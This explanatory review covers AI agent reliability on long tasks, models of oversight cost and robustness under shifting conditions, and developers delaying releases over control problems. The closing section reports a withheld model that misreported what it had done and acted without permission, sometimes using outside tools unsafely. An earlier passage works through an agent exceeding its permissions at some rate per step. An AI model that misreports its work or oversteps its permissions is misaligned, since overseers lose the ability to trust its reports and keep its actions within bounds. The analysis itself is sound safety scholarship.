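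Sinha and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same formula. A model can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s, so increasing the per-step accuracy p from 99% to 99.9% raises the number of steps it can complete half the time from 69 to 693. In their adding task, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could handle 432. If the steps were independent, the failure rate per step would be only 0.01% for GPT-5 and 0.05% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

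### Are the steps independent?

Models that answered without reasoning became more likely to make mistakes as the task went on, partly because the context grew longer and partly because their earlier errors made further errors more likely. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first addition, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of runs would have been free of errors at that point.

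METR's measurements of AI agents provide evidence on more realistic tasks. METR defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per minute fitted METR's data reasonably well. This implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15.

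Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted the success rate with a Weibull curve,

success rate = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task and s sets the scale. The risk of failure is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates for AI agents were around 0.6, which makes a large difference far from the 50% horizon:

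| Risk of failure during the task | Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | Success at ten times the 50% horizon | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 93% | 0.1% | 1/69 |
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 84% | 6% | About 1/1,200 |

Ord adds that a different curve fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull curve. The data therefore provide little evidence about performance at the high reliability that much useful work requires.

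They may not show a falling risk either. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a constant risk of 0.1 failures per hour and the other half carry a constant 2. The average risk starts at 1.05 per hour, but it is only 0.14 among attempts that survive two hours, because nearly all of those are on the easier tasks. The risk seems to fall although it is constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that neither type of curve fitted to METR's data can rule out a risk that rises within each task, however precisely the curve is measured.

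Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task. If the risk rises during a task, the two short successes are more likely than the long one. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's published runs and found no model for which the data showed a falling risk. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, the older of two data releases gave evidence against a constant or falling risk for all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. The newer release gave such evidence for three of the five such models that Zhao could test this way. But when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people doing, there was no such evidence for any of the ten models.

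The test assumes, among other things, that long tasks are not inherently harder per minute than short ones and that a long task is like a short one continued. The data are not sufficient to verify either assumption. The risk of failure may only appear to rise during a task because difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a person needs. If k really were 1.5, close to the median estimate in Zhao's main analysis of the newer release, doubling the length of a task with a 90% success rate would lower the rate to 74%, compared with 81% under independence.

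The 90% and 37% figures are only a reference point, because repeated errors can make the true success rate lower and an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can do better. METR's data also measure capability, in the sense of whether agents complete tasks. An agent can fail a task harmlessly or complete it by doing something its user prohibited. If an agent had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding its permissions at each step, it would do so at least once in 9.5% of 1,000-step tasks and 63% of 10,000-step tasks, however good its results were.

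### A model in which oversight depends on scope

*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (Li and Lu, 2026) proposes that the range of tasks a system may perform limits its safe use more than its capability does. The paper defines controllability as whether an outside check can block the system when necessary, not whether inputs can steer it to a chosen state. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

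They assume that overseers must be able to distinguish as many kinds of behaviour as the system shows. If M is the number of possible tasks and S is the share the system can do, the diversity of its behaviour, in bits, is

V = log₂(1 + M·S)

Oversight also decays, for example because staff leave and models change. The spending needed to maintain it is proportional to V. Because S cannot exceed 1, this spending is at most a constant times log₂(1 + M). Capability does not appear in this limit.

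Below the limit, however, capability does affect how much oversight is required. With 1,000 possible tasks, raising S from 10% to 100% increases V from 6.7 to 10 bits, so the oversight required rises by half. Capability has no further effect after that only because the model defines it as a share, which can't exceed 100%. In practice, developers often give a more capable system a wider range of tasks, so M would rise with capability too. But Li and Lu treat scope as a product decision, and a developer could keep it narrow.

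In this model, the speed of progress also matters. Suppose that oversight covers 10 bits and loses 20% of its coverage a year. Overseers must then add 2 bits a year to keep up, or 3 if the diversity of the system's behaviour also grows by 1 bit a year. Li and Lu assume that if coverage falls too far behind, oversight starts to break down and loses coverage faster. If the extra loss is 30% a year, overseers would have to add more than 5 bits a year to regain control, when 2 would have been enough to keep it. A short period of underinvestment could therefore have lasting effects.

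Li and Lu state that nobody has yet verified any of their claims on a real system or measured the rates of decay and productivity in their formulas. The audit costs they cite also contradict the logarithm, because they grew as a power of scope, with an exponent between 0 and 1. If the exponent were 0.5, expanding from 1,000 tasks to a million would multiply the cost by about 32, whereas the logarithm only doubles it. Their distinction between scope and capability is useful for deciding what to measure, but their model gives no reason to expect cheap oversight of a very general system.

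### Excess capacity when conditions shift

*Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) argues that extra capacity makes a model less robust where the rules change over time and data are scarce, as in medicine and finance. A flexible model can learn temporary patterns, such as one hospital's way of recording treatment, that a simple model cannot represent. Lukas scored 15 fields by how stable they are and reports that the score predicted whether simple or complex models would perform better in 13 of them.

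The result depends on what counts as winning. In unstable fields, Lukas could count a simple model as the winner if its performance dropped less than the complex model's, even if the complex model remained better. This happened in predicting deaths in intensive care, where performance was measured as the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

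| Model | Training period, 2008–2014 | 2015–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.760 |
| Logistic regression with nine expert-chosen measurements | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.739 |

The neural network's performance dropped far more than the simple model's but was still better in both later periods, so a hospital would have had no reason to prefer the simple model on accuracy. Some of the drop may also reflect ordinary memorisation of the training data. Because the two models used different inputs, the comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity.

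Ten of the 15 fields were unstable. Under changed conditions, the simple model scored higher in six of these, the two tied in one and the complex model scored higher in three. For example, in sepsis prediction a simple clinical score reached 0.74 and a widely used commercial model 0.63. Excess capacity can evidently be harmful when conditions change, but the fields are few and Lukas calls the synthesis exploratory. It also excludes language modelling, and Lukas accepts that scale helps where data are plentiful and the rules are stable. The claim is a warning against using a large model on a small, changing dataset, and it provides little evidence about whether larger general-purpose models have smaller margins.

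### Control in developers' decisions

Developers now delay or cancel models because of problems with control. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and that it more often went ahead without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

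In this case, capability rose while control got worse, though a change in training could have caused both. The reported problems concern the model's behavior in tests and don't show how large a disturbance it could withstand. OpenAI's decision is therefore evidence that controllability affects releases, but not that the company measures a margin.

Control also affects training. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had paused some internal training and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, with a safety review before each new stage. Reviewers consider whether the combined protections are enough for a model's capabilities and access, so the requirement can become stricter as models improve. The company says these rules slow its releases. This resembles the third case above, with delay as part of the trade-off.

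Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises an Axios report based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed a stage of pre-training to strengthen safety. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until they can be reliably controlled.

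Neither company has announced a general halt. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra five days before Pachocki's statement. Comparing it with GPT-6.1 on honesty and permission-seeking would help show whether the earlier decline resulted from greater capability. If GPT-6.2 is at least as capable and does better on both, OpenAI could have avoided the decline through training.
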